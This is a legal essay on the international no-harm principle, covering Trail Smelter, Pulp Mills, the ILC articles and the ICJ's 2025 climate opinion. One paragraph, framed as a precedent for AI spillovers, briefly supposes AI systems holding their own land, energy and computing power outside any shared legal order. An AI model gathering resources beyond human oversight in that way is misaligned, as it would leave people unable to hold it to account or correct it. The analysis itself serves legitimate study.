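# The No-Harm Principle in International Environmental Law as a Precedent for AI Spillovers

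## Sovereignty and harm that crosses borders: the basic concepts

The no-harm principle is a rule of international law that requires a state to prevent activities on its territory, or otherwise under its jurisdiction or control, from causing significant harm in other states. Lawyers apply it mainly to pollution and shared rivers. *The current state of development of the no significant harm principle* (McIntyre, 2020) traces the rule to an older duty of states to protect foreigners on their soil, and its use against pollution to a dispute between the United States and Canada over a smelter at Trail, British Columbia.

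A hypothetical smelter near a border illustrates the basic terms. A private company owns it and holds every permit local law requires. Wind carries sulphur dioxide from its chimney into the next country, where the gas scorches the wheat of farmers who had no say in those permits. A holder is any actor with exclusive control of territory or resources, here each of the two countries. The country with the smelter is the source state, and the country with the wheat is the affected state. The damage to the wheat is a spillover, or what economists call an externality, meaning an effect of one holder's activity on another holder that did not agree to it.

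### Sovereignty on both sides of the border

The source state's government can argue that what happens on its own land is its own business. The affected state's government can argue the same, since the gas is damaging its land. Both arguments rest on sovereignty, and both use the term correctly.

A much-cited account of sovereignty comes from the Island of Palmas award of 1928, a Permanent Court of Arbitration case between the United States and the Netherlands over the ownership of a small island. The arbitrator, Max Huber, described territorial sovereignty as a state's exclusive right to act as a state within its borders. He added that a state has a duty to protect the rights of other states within its territory, above all their "integrity and inviolability", in both peace and war. Huber reasoned that nations divide up the earth's surface to assure people everywhere a minimum of protection,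 so a state cannot use its territory only to exclude others. Environmental texts pair the same right and duty. Under Principle 2 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, which McIntyre quotes, states have the sovereign right to exploit their own resources and the responsibility to ensure that activities under their jurisdiction or control do not damage the environment of other states.

One way to resolve the conflict is to always favor the source state. The legal scholar Meshel describes this position, absolute territorial sovereignty, as an extreme theory of how states may use shared rivers. It is also called the Harmon doctrine, after the US Attorney General who advised in 1895 that the United States owed Mexico nothing for drawing off the water of the Rio Grande upstream. He argued that any other view would let the downstream country stop the upstream country's development. In 1906 the United States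 still signed a convention with Mexico to share the river and agreed to deliver water every year.

Letting the affected state win every time would be no more workable, since any country downwind could then close any factory upwind. The International Law Commission (ILC), the body of legal experts that drafts and codifies international law for the United Nations, took a position between the two in its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission wrote that a state's freedom to permit activities on its territory "is not unlimited". States likely to suffer harm have a right to take part in designing how the source state manages the risk, but no right to veto the activity. The articles cover activities that international law does not prohibit, so the source state cannot dismiss the affected state's concerns by pointing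 out that the smelter is lawful. The affected state could ask for talks about filters and warnings, but it could not use the articles alone to insist that the smelter close.

The harm must also be significant, meaning more than detectable, though it need not be serious or substantial. A lost harvest would qualify, but a faint smell of sulphur across the border would not.

How much the source state must give up in a particular case remains open. Robert Quentin-Baxter, the first of the ILC's special rapporteurs (the members who prepare its drafts) on liability for lawful activities, wrote in 1983 that there was "no simple formula" to reconcile one state's freedom of action with another's freedom from harm. Pemmaraju (2023), who later held the same post, quotes the passage at length in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*. Quentin-Baxter did find one constant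 in state practice: a state where a danger arises owes other states a duty to contain it, if possible on terms agreed between them.

### The legal terms, applied to the smelter

The source state could owe this duty under a treaty or under customary international law. A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it. The two governments might sign one that caps the smelter's monthly sulphur emissions. Customary international law consists of rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. The no-harm principle is a customary rule, so the source state owes the duty even if no treaty exists. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, held that the customary duty covers greenhouse gases and applies to every state, including those outside the climate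 treaties.

State responsibility is the set of consequences a state faces for breaking an international obligation. It must stop the conduct, not repeat it, and repair the injury. Under the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), a state commits a wrongful act when conduct that counts as its own breaches a duty it owes. In the smelter case, the duty is one of due diligence, a standard of care under which a state must take the measures reasonably expected of it but does not guarantee the result. The escape of gas is therefore not in itself a breach. If the source state's inspectors had ignored the chimney for ten years, that would very probably be a breach. If the government had required good filters and checked them, and freak weather had then trapped the gas over the fields and killed the wheat,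 there would be no breach. The ICJ likewise said of the climate that a state is responsible when it fails to take the measures within its power, and not simply because harm occurred.

The ICJ held that a state can be responsible for a breach whether or not the breach does damage. Causation becomes an issue later, when the affected state seeks reparation and must show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and its loss. In a dispute over sulphur and wheat, the affected state would have to show that sulphur killed the wheat, and not drought or disease, and then link that sulphur to what the source state's government failed to do.

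Attribution is the legal step that treats conduct as the act of a particular state or other party. It differs from tracing the gas to the chimney, although climate scientists also call that kind of work attribution. The smelter belongs to a private company, and under the ILC's general rule a state answers for its own organs and for those who act under their direction, instigation or control, but not for private persons as such. If a government ministry ran the smelter, running it would be the state's own conduct. Because the owner is private, the affected state has to complain about the government's failure to regulate. In the ILC's example, a state is not responsible for private individuals who seize an embassy, but it is responsible if it fails to take the necessary steps to protect the building or regain control of it. The ICJ reasoned in the same way about private emitters of greenhouse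 gases, and concluded that the question of attributing their conduct to the state does not arise.

This leaves the farmers with nothing where the source state took proper care and the wheat died anyway. Strict liability would close that gap. It requires compensation for harm even where the actor took due care and broke no rule, so the farmers' loss would be enough to establish a claim. States have been reluctant to accept it for themselves. The International Law Commission put the subject on its agenda in 1978, separately from state responsibility, because the existing framework had no good way to handle harm from lawful and careful conduct. In Pemmaraju's account, Julio Barbosa, who succeeded Quentin-Baxter, at first proposed that the source state itself bear strict liability. Critics objected that the activities were lawful. In the 1990s Barbosa moved the strict liability to the operator,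 here the smelting company, and left the state liable only for a failure of diligence. When the Commission later drafted principles for allocating such losses, it kept them separate from any claim against a state for breach of its duty to prevent harm.

The ICJ's 2025 opinion left the position reached in that debate largely unchanged. The Court found that the "polluter pays" principle does not apply directly between states unless a treaty provides for it, and that strict liability falls mostly on private actors, under national laws and industry-specific treaties. It accepted that wider forms of strict liability might be developing. For now, the farmers downwind of a well-regulated smelter can get compensation only if a treaty or a national law makes the company pay.

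### Law without an enforcer

Suppose the source state did ignore the chimney and refuses either to act or to pay. If the smelter and the farms were in one country, the farmers could sue, and the court would hear the case with or without the owner's consent. An international court can judge a state only if that state has agreed to it, a rule known as consent to jurisdiction. ELAC (2023), an Oxford institute that studies ethics, law and armed conflict, describes this as a major difference between international law and domestic legal systems. Two states can consent for a single dispute by signing a special agreement that defines what the court is to decide. A state can also accept the ICJ's jurisdiction in advance, but most have not. According to a 2025 United Nations budget document, all 193 member states are parties to the Court's Statute, and 74 of them recognise its jurisdiction as compulsory.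 A source state outside that group, with no relevant treaty or special agreement, can decline to appear.

The affected state may then take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to press a wrongdoing state to comply. If the two countries had a treaty on landing rights for aircraft, for example, the affected state might suspend the other's rights until the inspectors went back to work. Cutting voluntary aid would be retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act, because no rule obliges a state to give that aid.

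The ILC set conditions on countermeasures. They must not involve force, must be proportionate to the injury, and must be reversible as far as possible, because their purpose is compliance, not punishment. The injured state must first demand that the other comply, and must offer to negotiate. It also acts at its own risk. If the source state turns out to have been diligent, there was no breach, and the state that suspended the landing rights has itself broken the law. The Commission called countermeasures "a feature of a decentralized system" and admitted that they were open to abuse, especially because states are unequal. A small farming country that suspends a treaty with a large industrial neighbour may well lose more than the neighbour does. It also cannot count on help from other states. The Commission described countermeasures by uninjured states as controversial, with little practice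 behind them.

No world government enforces international law. Huber remarked in 1928 that it does not rest on "any super-State organisation", and this is still true. The UN Security Council can order sanctions or the use of force, but its mandate is international peace and security, so it is unlikely to take up a case about damage to a few thousand hectares of wheat. Treaties, customary duties and judgments ultimately depend on states choosing to comply, or on other states that can impose consequences for refusing.

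Advanced AI raises the same problem in a more general form. Suppose that states, companies and AI systems divided control of land, energy, factories and computing power among themselves, each free to act as it liked within its own holding. (The strategy-stealing argument in AI alignment, which holds that people could keep their share of influence by copying the strategies AI systems use to gain theirs, suggests a similar picture.) Could the others enforce limits on what leaves any one holding, whether smoke, a pathogen or faulty software? States are the nearest existing case, since each has exclusive control of its territory, their power is very unequal and no ruler is above them. But even hostile states share a legal order, in that they recognise one another as parties, accept some common rules and have ways to settle disputes. An AI system with its own resources might be entirely outside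 that order.

### Three tests for the record

Whether the no-harm principle works can be divided into three questions: whether states recognise the duty, whether they change their behaviour so that less harm crosses the border than otherwise would, and whether victims receive compensation.

The answers to these questions can differ. In 1895 the United States denied that it owed Mexico any water, but in 1906 it agreed to supply some. Its behaviour changed without any clear recognition of a duty. A government might pay the wheat farmers as a gesture while admitting nothing. It might also fit the chimney with filters under a new treaty without compensating the farmers for ten years of lost harvests.

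Recognition is by far the easiest of the three to find. On 20 May 2026 the UN General Assembly backed the ICJ's climate opinion by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions (IISD, *UN Initiates Follow-up to ICJ Opinion on Climate Change*, 2026). The opinion is not binding, and the United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia voted against the resolution. Climate Rights International, a campaign group, complained that the follow-up mechanism rules out any assessment of whether states comply (*Flawed Resolution Affirms Landmark ICJ Climate Opinion*, 2026). McIntyre found a similar gap in disputes over shared rivers, where states universally accept the rule but formal findings that a state has broken it are rare, even though river damage shows quickly and its source is fairly easy to identify. Such findings may be rare because states mostly comply, because they settle privately, or because injured states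 see no point in a claim. McIntyre's explanation is that the rule is too vague to litigate with confidence, so states resort to negotiated settlements and treaty procedures, with very limited success.

The tests call for different kinds of evidence. Legal texts and rulings are good evidence of recognition, but a government can endorse a declaration without ever inspecting the smelter that causes the harm. A close reading of one arbitration can show how recognition, abatement and payment came about together and what they required, but not how often that happens. Arbitrated disputes are also an unusual sample because both states agreed to be judged. Records of claims and payments are direct evidence of compensation, but they omit victims who never filed a claim.

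Measurement is the best evidence of behaviour, but sulphur readings may fall after a treaty enters into force only because the price of coal has changed. Judging the treaty's effect therefore requires an estimate of what emissions would have been without it. Models and experiments can isolate the cause in a way that field data seldom can. They can also test whether an agreement can be self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps it because doing so serves that party better than leaving or cheating. But a student playing for small sums in a laboratory is a poor stand-in for a government. Dealings between rivals involve real stakes and a real temptation to cheat, but there are few cases, and the outcome of each had several causes.

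## What legal texts and court rulings require

The no-harm principle became customary law through court rulings and government declarations over some eighty years. The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) contains the full text of the climate opinion of 23 July 2025, in which the Court traced that history and applied the rule to greenhouse gases. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on prevention are the fullest source on what a government must do in practice.

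### How the duty became custom

In the 1941 Trail Smelter award, the tribunal declared that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious and clearly proven injury by fumes in another state. Eight years later, the International Court of Justice decided Corfu Channel, a case about naval mines in Albanian waters that damaged British warships. It held that a state must not "allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights. This duty was not limited to pollution, but it applied only where the government knew of the danger.

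Principle 21 of the declaration from the 1972 UN Conference on the Human Environment in Stockholm pairs a state's right to exploit its resources with a responsibility for damage abroad. It leaves out the word "knowingly". Principle 2 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, which was modeled on it, keeps this pairing and adds that states may follow their own developmental policies as well as their environmental ones. Both principles also protect areas that belong to no state, such as the high seas. Neither declaration is binding, and neither sets a threshold of harm.

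In 1996 the ICJ advised the General Assembly on whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was lawful. The Court wrote that states have a general obligation to ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states and of areas beyond national control, and that this obligation "is now part of the corpus of international law". Because the opinion was advisory, the Court did not have to decide whether any particular polluter had breached the obligation.

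In 2005 Uruguay authorised one of the largest pulp mills in the world on the bank of the river that forms its boundary with Argentina (Payne 2010, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*). Argentina objected strenuously, and the mill opened in November 2007. In its 2010 *Pulp Mills* judgment, the International Court of Justice held that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid activities on its territory that cause significant damage to another state's environment. According to the Court's press release, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations to co-operate with Argentina and with the two countries' river commission while it was planning the mills, but it had not breached its substantive obligations to protect the river when it authorised the large mill.

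The Court returned to the subject in 2015 in two disputes between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), Costa Rica complained that Nicaragua had occupied some of its territory and dug a channel there, while Nicaragua complained about a road that Costa Rica was building along the San Juan River. According to the International Court of Justice's press release *Construction of a Road in Costa Rica along the San Juan River* (2015), the Court found that Nicaragua had violated Costa Rica's territorial sovereignty and that Costa Rica had breached its duty to carry out an environmental impact assessment for the road. In Pulp Mills, the Court had discussed such assessments for industrial projects that affect a shared resource. It now said that the underlying principle covers any proposed activity that may cause significant harm across a border.

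A customary rule needs both general practice and acceptance as law. When the Court set out the prevention duty in 2025, it relied mostly on earlier judicial statements and on the general agreement of the participants in the proceedings. It did not survey how often governments stop pollution from crossing borders. The evidence that the duty is custom is therefore much stronger for acceptance than for practice.

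### Which activities the duty covers

The no-harm duty applies only to activities under a state's jurisdiction or control. A smelter falls under the jurisdiction of the state where it is located, and a ship on the high seas usually falls under that of its flag state. Control matters when a state holds land unlawfully. The International Law Commission cited the ICJ's opinion on Namibia, which South Africa kept administering after it had lost any title to do so. The Court held that South Africa still owed duties to other states there, because liability rests on "physical control of a territory, and not sovereignty or legitimacy of title". An occupying power therefore owes the duty even if it admits that the land is not its own.

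Under the 2001 articles, the harm must also result from the physical consequences of the activity. The Commission excluded harm from monetary, social and economic policy to keep the subject manageable, so the articles don't cover a rise in interest rates that puts people out of work in a neighbouring country. In the Commission's example of a weapons stockpile, the articles cover the risk that the weapons will explode by accident, but not the risk that someone will fire them. In an earlier draft of the commentary, the International Law Commission (2001) added that the consequences must not flow "from an intervening policy decision". The final version omits those words but keeps the example.

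The activity must carry a risk of significant harm. The Commission defined this risk to include both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. The definition considers the combined effect of how likely an accident is and how much damage it would do. To illustrate with figures the Commission did not use, a one-in-two chance of $10 million in damage and a one-in-10,000 chance of $50 billion in damage both have an expected cost of $5 million, and the definition would probably cover both. A smelter whose fumes damage a neighbouring country's wheat most summers resembles the first, and a nuclear reactor near the border resembles the second. A one-in-10,000 chance of $10 million in damage would probably fall outside the definition, because the Commission excluded activities with only a very low probability of harm that is significant but not disastrous.

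Risk in this scheme is judged objectively, by what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known. A company that underestimates a danger, or is unaware of it, therefore still creates a risk in the legal sense. If no informed observer could have foreseen the accident, there was no risk, however bad the result. An activity can also become risky later, as in the Commission's example of a safe reservoir weakened by an earthquake. Governments have a continuing duty to look for such activities.

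The threshold for harm has fallen since the earliest cases. The Trail Smelter tribunal required "serious consequence", and the arbitrators in the Lake Lanoux dispute between France and Spain also used the word "seriously". The Commission chose the lower standard of significant harm, which it defined as a real detrimental effect on, for example, health, industry, property, farming or the environment, measurable by factual and objective standards. States must tolerate lesser harm from one another. The Commission admitted that "significant" is ambiguous and involves a value judgement that changes over time. The loss of a marsh or fish that nobody valued in 1950 may therefore count as significant today.

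### What a careful government must do

Once an activity meets these conditions, the source state must act with due diligence. The Commission described this as the care expected of "a good Government", one with a legal system and enough resources to control and monitor dangerous activities. In Pulp Mills the Court required states to adopt rules and to exercise "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement", so a strict emissions law that no inspector applies does not meet the standard.

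Under the 2001 articles, no one may start a hazardous activity without the state's permission, and the state must review permits it has already issued. If an operator breaks the terms of a permit, the state must act and, where necessary, withdraw it.

Before granting permission, the state must have an assessment of the possible harm abroad to people, property and the environment. Costa Rica missed this step. The ICJ has held that customary law does not specify the content of the assessment, so each state largely decides it. The Commission noted that the operator normally carries out the study under government guidelines. A smelting company could therefore assess the harm from its own smoke, but some authority must evaluate the assessment, and the state must accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions.

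If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, the source state must notify the states likely to suffer it and send them the technical information. Under the articles, it must then wait up to six months for their replies before making its decision. Either side can ask for consultations, which both must conduct in good faith.

The factors the Commission listed for the two governments to weigh include the size of the risk, the value of the project to the source state, the cost of prevention and each side's willingness to share it, and whether the project could go elsewhere. Another factor is the standard that the affected state applies to similar activities at home, so a country that doesn't limit emissions from its own smelters will find it harder to demand expensive filters across the border.

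The affected state has no veto, so the source state may go ahead if the talks fail. It must still take the affected state's interests into account.

A state that was not notified of a dangerous project can also start the process if it has reasonable grounds to fear harm and documents them. If the source state still denies that it had to give notice, and the other state is not satisfied with its answer, the two must consult. During consultations, the source state must, if asked, arrange feasible measures to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, suspend the activity for a reasonable period.

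These details do not all have the same legal force. According to Pemmaraju, the General Assembly only took note of the articles in 2001. The International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, a web page from July 2015, lists no treaty based on them. The ICJ has recognised assessment, notification and consultation as part of due diligence, but in looser terms than the articles do. It said in 2025 that due diligence "sometimes" implies a duty to notify and consult, where a planned activity creates a risk of significant harm and the states need to talk to work out how to prevent it. It did not mention a six-month wait.

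### What makes the standard stricter or looser

The Alabama arbitration settled that a government cannot excuse a failure to act by saying that its own statutes gave it no power to do so. The United States claimed against Britain for failing, as a neutral, to stop warships leaving British ports to fight for the Confederacy. Britain argued that due diligence meant "such care as Governments ordinarily employ in their domestic concerns", while the United States wanted a standard proportional to what was at stake. The tribunal leaned towards the American version and criticised Britain for overlooking a neutral's obligation to amend its laws when they were insufficient.

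The standard still varies. The more likely and serious the harm, the more care a state must take, so a nuclear plant calls for much closer supervision than a paper mill. In its climate opinion, the Court said that states must actively look for the information they need to judge a risk, and that strong scientific evidence of probable harm makes the standard more demanding for all states. The Court also expects states to use suitable technology when it is readily available, though cost may be a crucial factor in what is reasonable. International standards count too, and these may include non-binding recommendations.

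A rich state with a large environmental agency must do more than a poor one, and the requirements grow as a country develops. If a government lacks the resources to obtain scientific information or act on it properly, its failure to take preventive measures may not be a breach. But the Court added that a lack of means cannot justify undue delay or a general exemption.

One of the harder questions in drafting the 2001 articles was how much a government has to know. Pemmaraju recalls that developing countries objected to being held responsible for foreign-controlled factories whose dangers the host government could not assess. They had in mind the gas disaster in Bhopal, India, at a chemical plant that the American company Union Carbide controlled and managed. In 1989 Julio Barbosa, then the special rapporteur, proposed that a state should be accountable only if it knew of the risk or had the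 means of knowing. He later proposed presuming that the state knew unless the evidence showed otherwise, but this did not satisfy those countries. In the final commentary, the Commission wrote that the state must have known, or should have known, that the activity carried a risk of significant harm.

### The disputed status of precaution

Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Suppose early studies suggest that dust from the smelter is building up in a lake across the border and may permanently poison the fish. A government that follows Principle 15 would order cheap dust controls now, even though the biologists still disagree.

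Lawyers dispute whether precaution is a binding rule of custom in its own right or a guide to applying other rules. Its name is also unsettled, and the ICJ avoids choosing by writing "precautionary approach or principle". The International Law Commission called it "a very general rule of conduct of prudence", which falls short of a definite obligation.

A state may also fail when it cites an uncertain danger to escape another obligation. In 1997 Hungary argued before the ICJ that ecological risks entitled it to terminate a treaty with Slovakia on a system of Danube dams. As the Commission recounts, the Court found the peril vague and said that Hungary had other means of dealing with it. But the Court told both countries to look again at the environmental effects of the power plant.

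In 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, the court for disputes under the UN's convention on the oceans, held that precaution is an integral part of due diligence. It reasoned that a state which disregards "plausible indications of potential risks" fails in that duty. The ICJ agreed in 2025, and listed precaution among the principles that guide the interpretation of binding rules, separately from the customary duties to prevent harm and to co-operate. Ignoring credible early warnings can now be evidence of a breach. It remains unsettled whether a state that otherwise takes due care could still breach a separate duty of precaution.

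### The climate opinion of 2025

The no-harm rule grew out of a dispute over one smelter and one neighbouring state, which makes it hard to apply to climate change. Every state emits greenhouse gases and suffers some of the effects, and no single source causes a flood. Some participants told the ICJ that the duty to prevent harm covers only direct damage across a border, and some argued that the climate treaties had displaced general law on the subject. The Court rejected both arguments. It pointed out that its 1996 statement already covered areas beyond national control, and it found no sign that states had meant the treaties to exclude other rules.

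The Court also held that states owe the duty even when the harm comes from many activities that are each insignificant alone. It called the standard of due diligence for the climate "stringent" because the science is so well established. A state that fully complies with the climate treaties in good faith has probably met most of its customary duty, though not necessarily all of it. A state that is not party to the treaties has to show that its own policies meet the standard.

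The Court held that when many states contribute to a harm, an injured state may separately invoke the responsibility of each one that has committed a wrongful act. Scientists can work out each country's share of past and present emissions, and a court can hold a state responsible for part of an injury. The Court acknowledged that the number of contributors may make it harder to determine how much harm one state's breach has caused.

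A state is responsible for companies' emissions only if it fails in its duty to regulate them. The Court was more specific about governments' own conduct, saying that a state may commit a wrongful act by failing to protect the climate, including through fossil fuel production, exploration licences and subsidies.

**Causation.** The Court said that an injured state could possibly prove causation for climate damage, but it did not accept that courts should presume it. Some participants had argued for such a presumption, and others that proof was never possible. A claimant must first show that climate change caused a particular event or trend, such as a drought, which science can often establish. It must then prove, in each case, how far the damage is due to a particular state or group of states. The Court conceded that the link is "more tenuous" than for local pollution, and no state has yet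 tested this in a contested climate case before it.

**Duties owed to all states.** The Court held that states owe these obligations to the international community as a whole (obligations *erga omnes*). A state that has suffered no injury can therefore bring a claim, though it still needs a court with jurisdiction. It can demand that the state in breach stop, promise not to repeat the breach, and repair the injury to the victims, but it cannot claim reparation for itself.

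*Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025), a resolution from the Institute of International Law's session in Rabat, applies a similar approach to areas that no state owns. It covers the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace. It uses the Commission's two-part idea of risk and adds long-term effects. The Institute, an association of scholars and practitioners, considers that any state may invoke another's responsibility and take lawful action to ensure compliance. The resolution does not settle which actions are lawful, and countermeasures by uninjured states remain controversial. The Institute said it wanted both to clarify and to develop the rules, so the text is partly a proposal.

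In principle, a state in breach owes full reparation. For climate damage, the Court suggested that this might mean rebuilding infrastructure or restoring ecosystems. Where restoration is impossible, the state must pay compensation. On this point the Court drew on its 2018 judgment that environmental damage is itself compensable. If the exact loss is uncertain, a court may, in exceptional cases, award a lump sum within the range that the evidence supports. Reparation can also include an apology or a formal acknowledgement. The Court did not identify any state that owed reparation or calculate any sums, because the General Assembly had not asked it to.

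The General Assembly backed the opinion on 20 May 2026 in a resolution that Vanuatu and several other countries had prepared. The resolution called on states to take all possible steps to avoid significant damage to the climate. According to UN Geneva's *General Assembly backs historic World Court climate crisis ruling*, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia and Yemen voted against it. A customary rule does not need unanimous support, and some of these governments might have objected to the wording or the follow-up rather than to the duty itself. But a rule about greenhouse gases particularly needs to constrain large oil producers, and the United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia are three of the largest.

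### Whether so flexible a duty constrains states

A sceptic can object that a duty like this forbids very little. It requires only conduct that is reasonable given the state's wealth, the price of technology, the science of the day and the circumstances of the case. A government with competent lawyers can nearly always cite one of these to explain why it did no more. The vagueness also helps the source state when the facts are in dispute, as the Pulp Mills judgment illustrates. Cariboni (2010), in *World Court Highlights Environmental Vulnerability of Uruguay River*, quotes the Court's finding that there was "no conclusive evidence" that Uruguay had acted without due diligence, and concludes that the case exposed the weakness of the rules against pollution. *The case concerning the pulp mills on the river Uruguay*, an article that a Spanish online journal reposted in 2025, argues that the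 Court settled every disputed point in the way most favourable to the state promoting the project.

The International Law Commission considered a partial remedy in its June 2001 draft, which put a greater burden of proof on the source state if the two sides disagreed about whether that state had complied. The Commission left this paragraph out of its final commentary on the duty of prevention. The omission probably matters, because an affected state usually has less access than the source state to the factory and its records.

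The judges in Pulp Mills also disagreed about the Court's method. Cançado Trindade wrote in *Separate opinion of Judge Cançado Trindade* that he would rather have dwelt on legal principles than on chemical substances, which his colleagues had focused on. This bears on the objection because, if judges go through the discharge figures one by one and give general principles little weight, the claimant's case depends heavily on its measurements.

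The procedural duties are much less flexible, which is the best reply to the sceptic. Judges may argue for years about whether a filter was good enough, but a state either carried out an assessment before it built the road or did not. Both Uruguay and Costa Rica lost on procedural points. McIntyre, in *The World Court's Ongoing Contribution to International Water Law*, stresses that in Pulp Mills the Court linked notifying a neighbour of new projects to meeting the duty of due diligence. A state that keeps its plans secret therefore risks a breach however little its project pollutes. The Court also held that states can be responsible for procedural breaches separately from substantive ones.

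The substantive standard also sets requirements that a state can fail to meet. After a fire at a Sandoz chemical warehouse near Basel polluted the Rhine in 1986, the Swiss government acknowledged, without a court ruling, that it had shown a lack of due diligence in regulating the industry. The ICJ has said that whether a state met the standard is an objective question, so a government's own opinion of its efforts does not decide the matter.

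This reply works better for procedure than for pollution levels. The rule puts real pressure on a government to study a project and to warn and listen to its neighbours, but much less pressure on it to limit the pollution that crosses the border. A state can assess a planned mill, notify its neighbours, wait, consult them in good faith and then build it, and it will often have complied.

The texts show, about as firmly as documents can, that states recognize the no-harm duty. Governments endorsed it in 1972 and 1992, the judges of the ICJ affirmed it unanimously in 2025, and 141 states backed the result the following year. The texts are a poor guide to compliance, because judges see only the disputes that reach them. Those disputes don't show how many smelters got filters because of the rule, or how many went without. The Court wrote in 2025 that international law has "an important but ultimately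 limited role" in solving the climate problem.

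## The Trail Smelter arbitration in detail

The smelter at Trail, British Columbia, stands in a gorge on the Columbia River, about seven miles from the United States border. Between 1928 and 1941, a joint commission and then an arbitral tribunal determined how much damage its smoke did in Washington State, what Canada should pay and how the plant should run. The United Nations' *Trail smelter case (United States, Canada)* (1941) reprints the treaty that set up the tribunal and both of its awards. Unusually, these documents contain evidence on recognition, behaviour and compensation together.

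### From a farmer's complaint to a joint commission

The Consolidated Mining and Smelting Company of Canada smelted lead and zinc at Trail. In the mid-1920s it built two stacks 409 feet high and greatly increased its output. Its sulphur emissions rose from about 4,700 tons a month in 1924 to nearly 10,000 in 1930. Each ton of sulphur makes about two tons of sulphur dioxide. The gas travelled down the river valley into Stevens County, Washington, where people cut timber and grew alfalfa, hay and grain.

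J. H. Stroh, who farmed a few miles south of the border, made the first formal complaint in 1926. The company investigated, concluded that its smoke was doing damage, and paid a number of farmers in private settlements. The settlements stopped in August 1928, when local people formed a Citizens' Protective Association whose members agreed not to settle without the written consent of most of its directors.

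The company might also have bought smoke easements, which are rights to let smoke drift over someone else's land. An American smelter at Northport, Washington, had bought easements covering nearly 7,900 acres before it closed in 1921. The tribunal never ruled on the disputed question of whether Washington law allowed a Canadian company to do the same.

The US government took up the complaints in 1927. In 1928 the US and Canada referred them to the International Joint Commission, a standing body they had created under their 1909 treaty on boundary waters. The Commission could investigate and recommend, but its reports did not bind either government.

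In the International Joint Commission's *Injury to property in the State of Washington* (1931), the six commissioners unanimously put all the damage up to 1 January 1932 at $350,000. They excluded the lost trade of Northport's businesses and the county's lost taxes as "too remote and indefinite". The company was already building three plants to turn the sulphur in its smoke into sulphuric acid. Together with a smaller pilot plant, these would remove 123.6 tons of sulphur a day, or about 35 percent of the total. The company put the cost at more than $10 million, most of which it had already spent. The commissioners wanted it to keep cutting its fumes until they did no damage in the United States.

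The report defined damage as whatever the two governments considered "appreciable". The company would not have had to cut emissions to prevent occasional damage from air pockets or unusual weather, though it would still have had to pay for that damage. Canada wanted to adopt the report, but the United States objected to this definition. In February 1933, the United States complained that the smoke was still doing harm.

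### The 1935 convention and the first award

The two governments signed a convention in Ottawa in April 1935. Canada agreed to pay the $350,000 for damage before 1932, and did so that November. The convention created a tribunal to address later damage, made up of three jurists: Charles Warren from the United States, Robert Greenshields from Quebec and Jan Frans Hostie, a Belgian, as chairman. Each government could appoint a scientist to assist the tribunal.

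The convention required the tribunal to decide four questions: whether the smelter had caused damage in Washington since the start of 1932 and, if so, what should be paid for it; whether the smelter should have to refrain from causing damage in future; what controls it should adopt; and what compensation, if any, should follow from the answers to the second and third questions. The tribunal was to apply US law and practice on such matters as well as international law, and to seek a solution "just to all parties concerned".

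The United States claimed about $2.1 million, including interest. In April 1938 the tribunal awarded $78,000, less than 4 percent of the claim, for damage between January 1932 and October 1937. It allowed $62,000 for farmland and other open land, and $16,000 for timber. It rejected the claims for livestock, for property in Northport and for businesses whose customers had become poorer. It also refused to reimburse the US government for the cost of its investigations, which the American lawyers had presented as damages for a violation of sovereignty.

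The tribunal awarded a small amount partly because the evidence was poor. Experts agreed that the trees were in bad condition, but the American witnesses mostly blamed sulphur dioxide, while the Canadian witnesses blamed insects, drought, logging and fire. Advisers had recommended a survey of the timber in 1930, but neither government made one as of 1 January 1932, the date from which the tribunal had to count the damage. The tribunal therefore had to use older surveys to estimate how much timber was standing then.

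The tribunal followed the US Supreme Court's view that once a claimant has proved an injury, a court may settle the amount of damages by reasonable inference, without exact proof. To assess crop damage, it compared yields inside and outside the affected area, and used weather data and readings from automatic sulphur dioxide recorders.

Both governments' witnesses thought that surface winds carried the gas down the valley. But recorders many miles apart often registered gas at almost the same moment, which a slow surface wind could not explain. The tribunal concluded that the gas moved in a stream higher up and reached the ground when the layers of air mixed. A good system of control would have to account for the upper air, and nobody yet knew enough about it, so the tribunal postponed its final decision and ordered a trial period, which ran until October 1940 at Canada's expense.

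### The rule of 1941

In its final award of March 1941, the tribunal held that no state may "use or permit the use of its territory" so as to injure another by fumes. The rule applies only if the case is of "serious consequence" and there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury.

The "serious consequence" condition sets a higher threshold of harm than the "significant harm" that later law requires. "Clear and convincing evidence" is a standard of proof. In American law, it means showing that something is more than probably true, but not proving it beyond reasonable doubt. An affected state would therefore lose if it could show only that smoke was slightly more likely than drought to have killed its wheat.

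The tribunal knew of no earlier international decision on air or water pollution, so it took both conditions from disputes between American states. In one, Missouri complained about sewage from Illinois. The Supreme Court said it would intervene only if the case was of serious magnitude and "clearly and fully proved", and noted that Missouri's own towns put sewage in the river. In another, the Court said that a state asking it to use its extraordinary power to control another state's conduct bears a heavier burden than a private claimant. The tribunal considered its own power over Canada equally extraordinary.

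The tribunal used a Swiss case as an example of how far a duty to prevent cross-border harm goes. The canton of Solothurn objected to a shooting range in neighbouring Aargau that endangered its territory. The Swiss federal court first stopped the shooting, then allowed it to resume once Aargau had improved the range. The court held that Solothurn could not demand the removal of every danger, or more precautions than a range in the interior of a canton would need.

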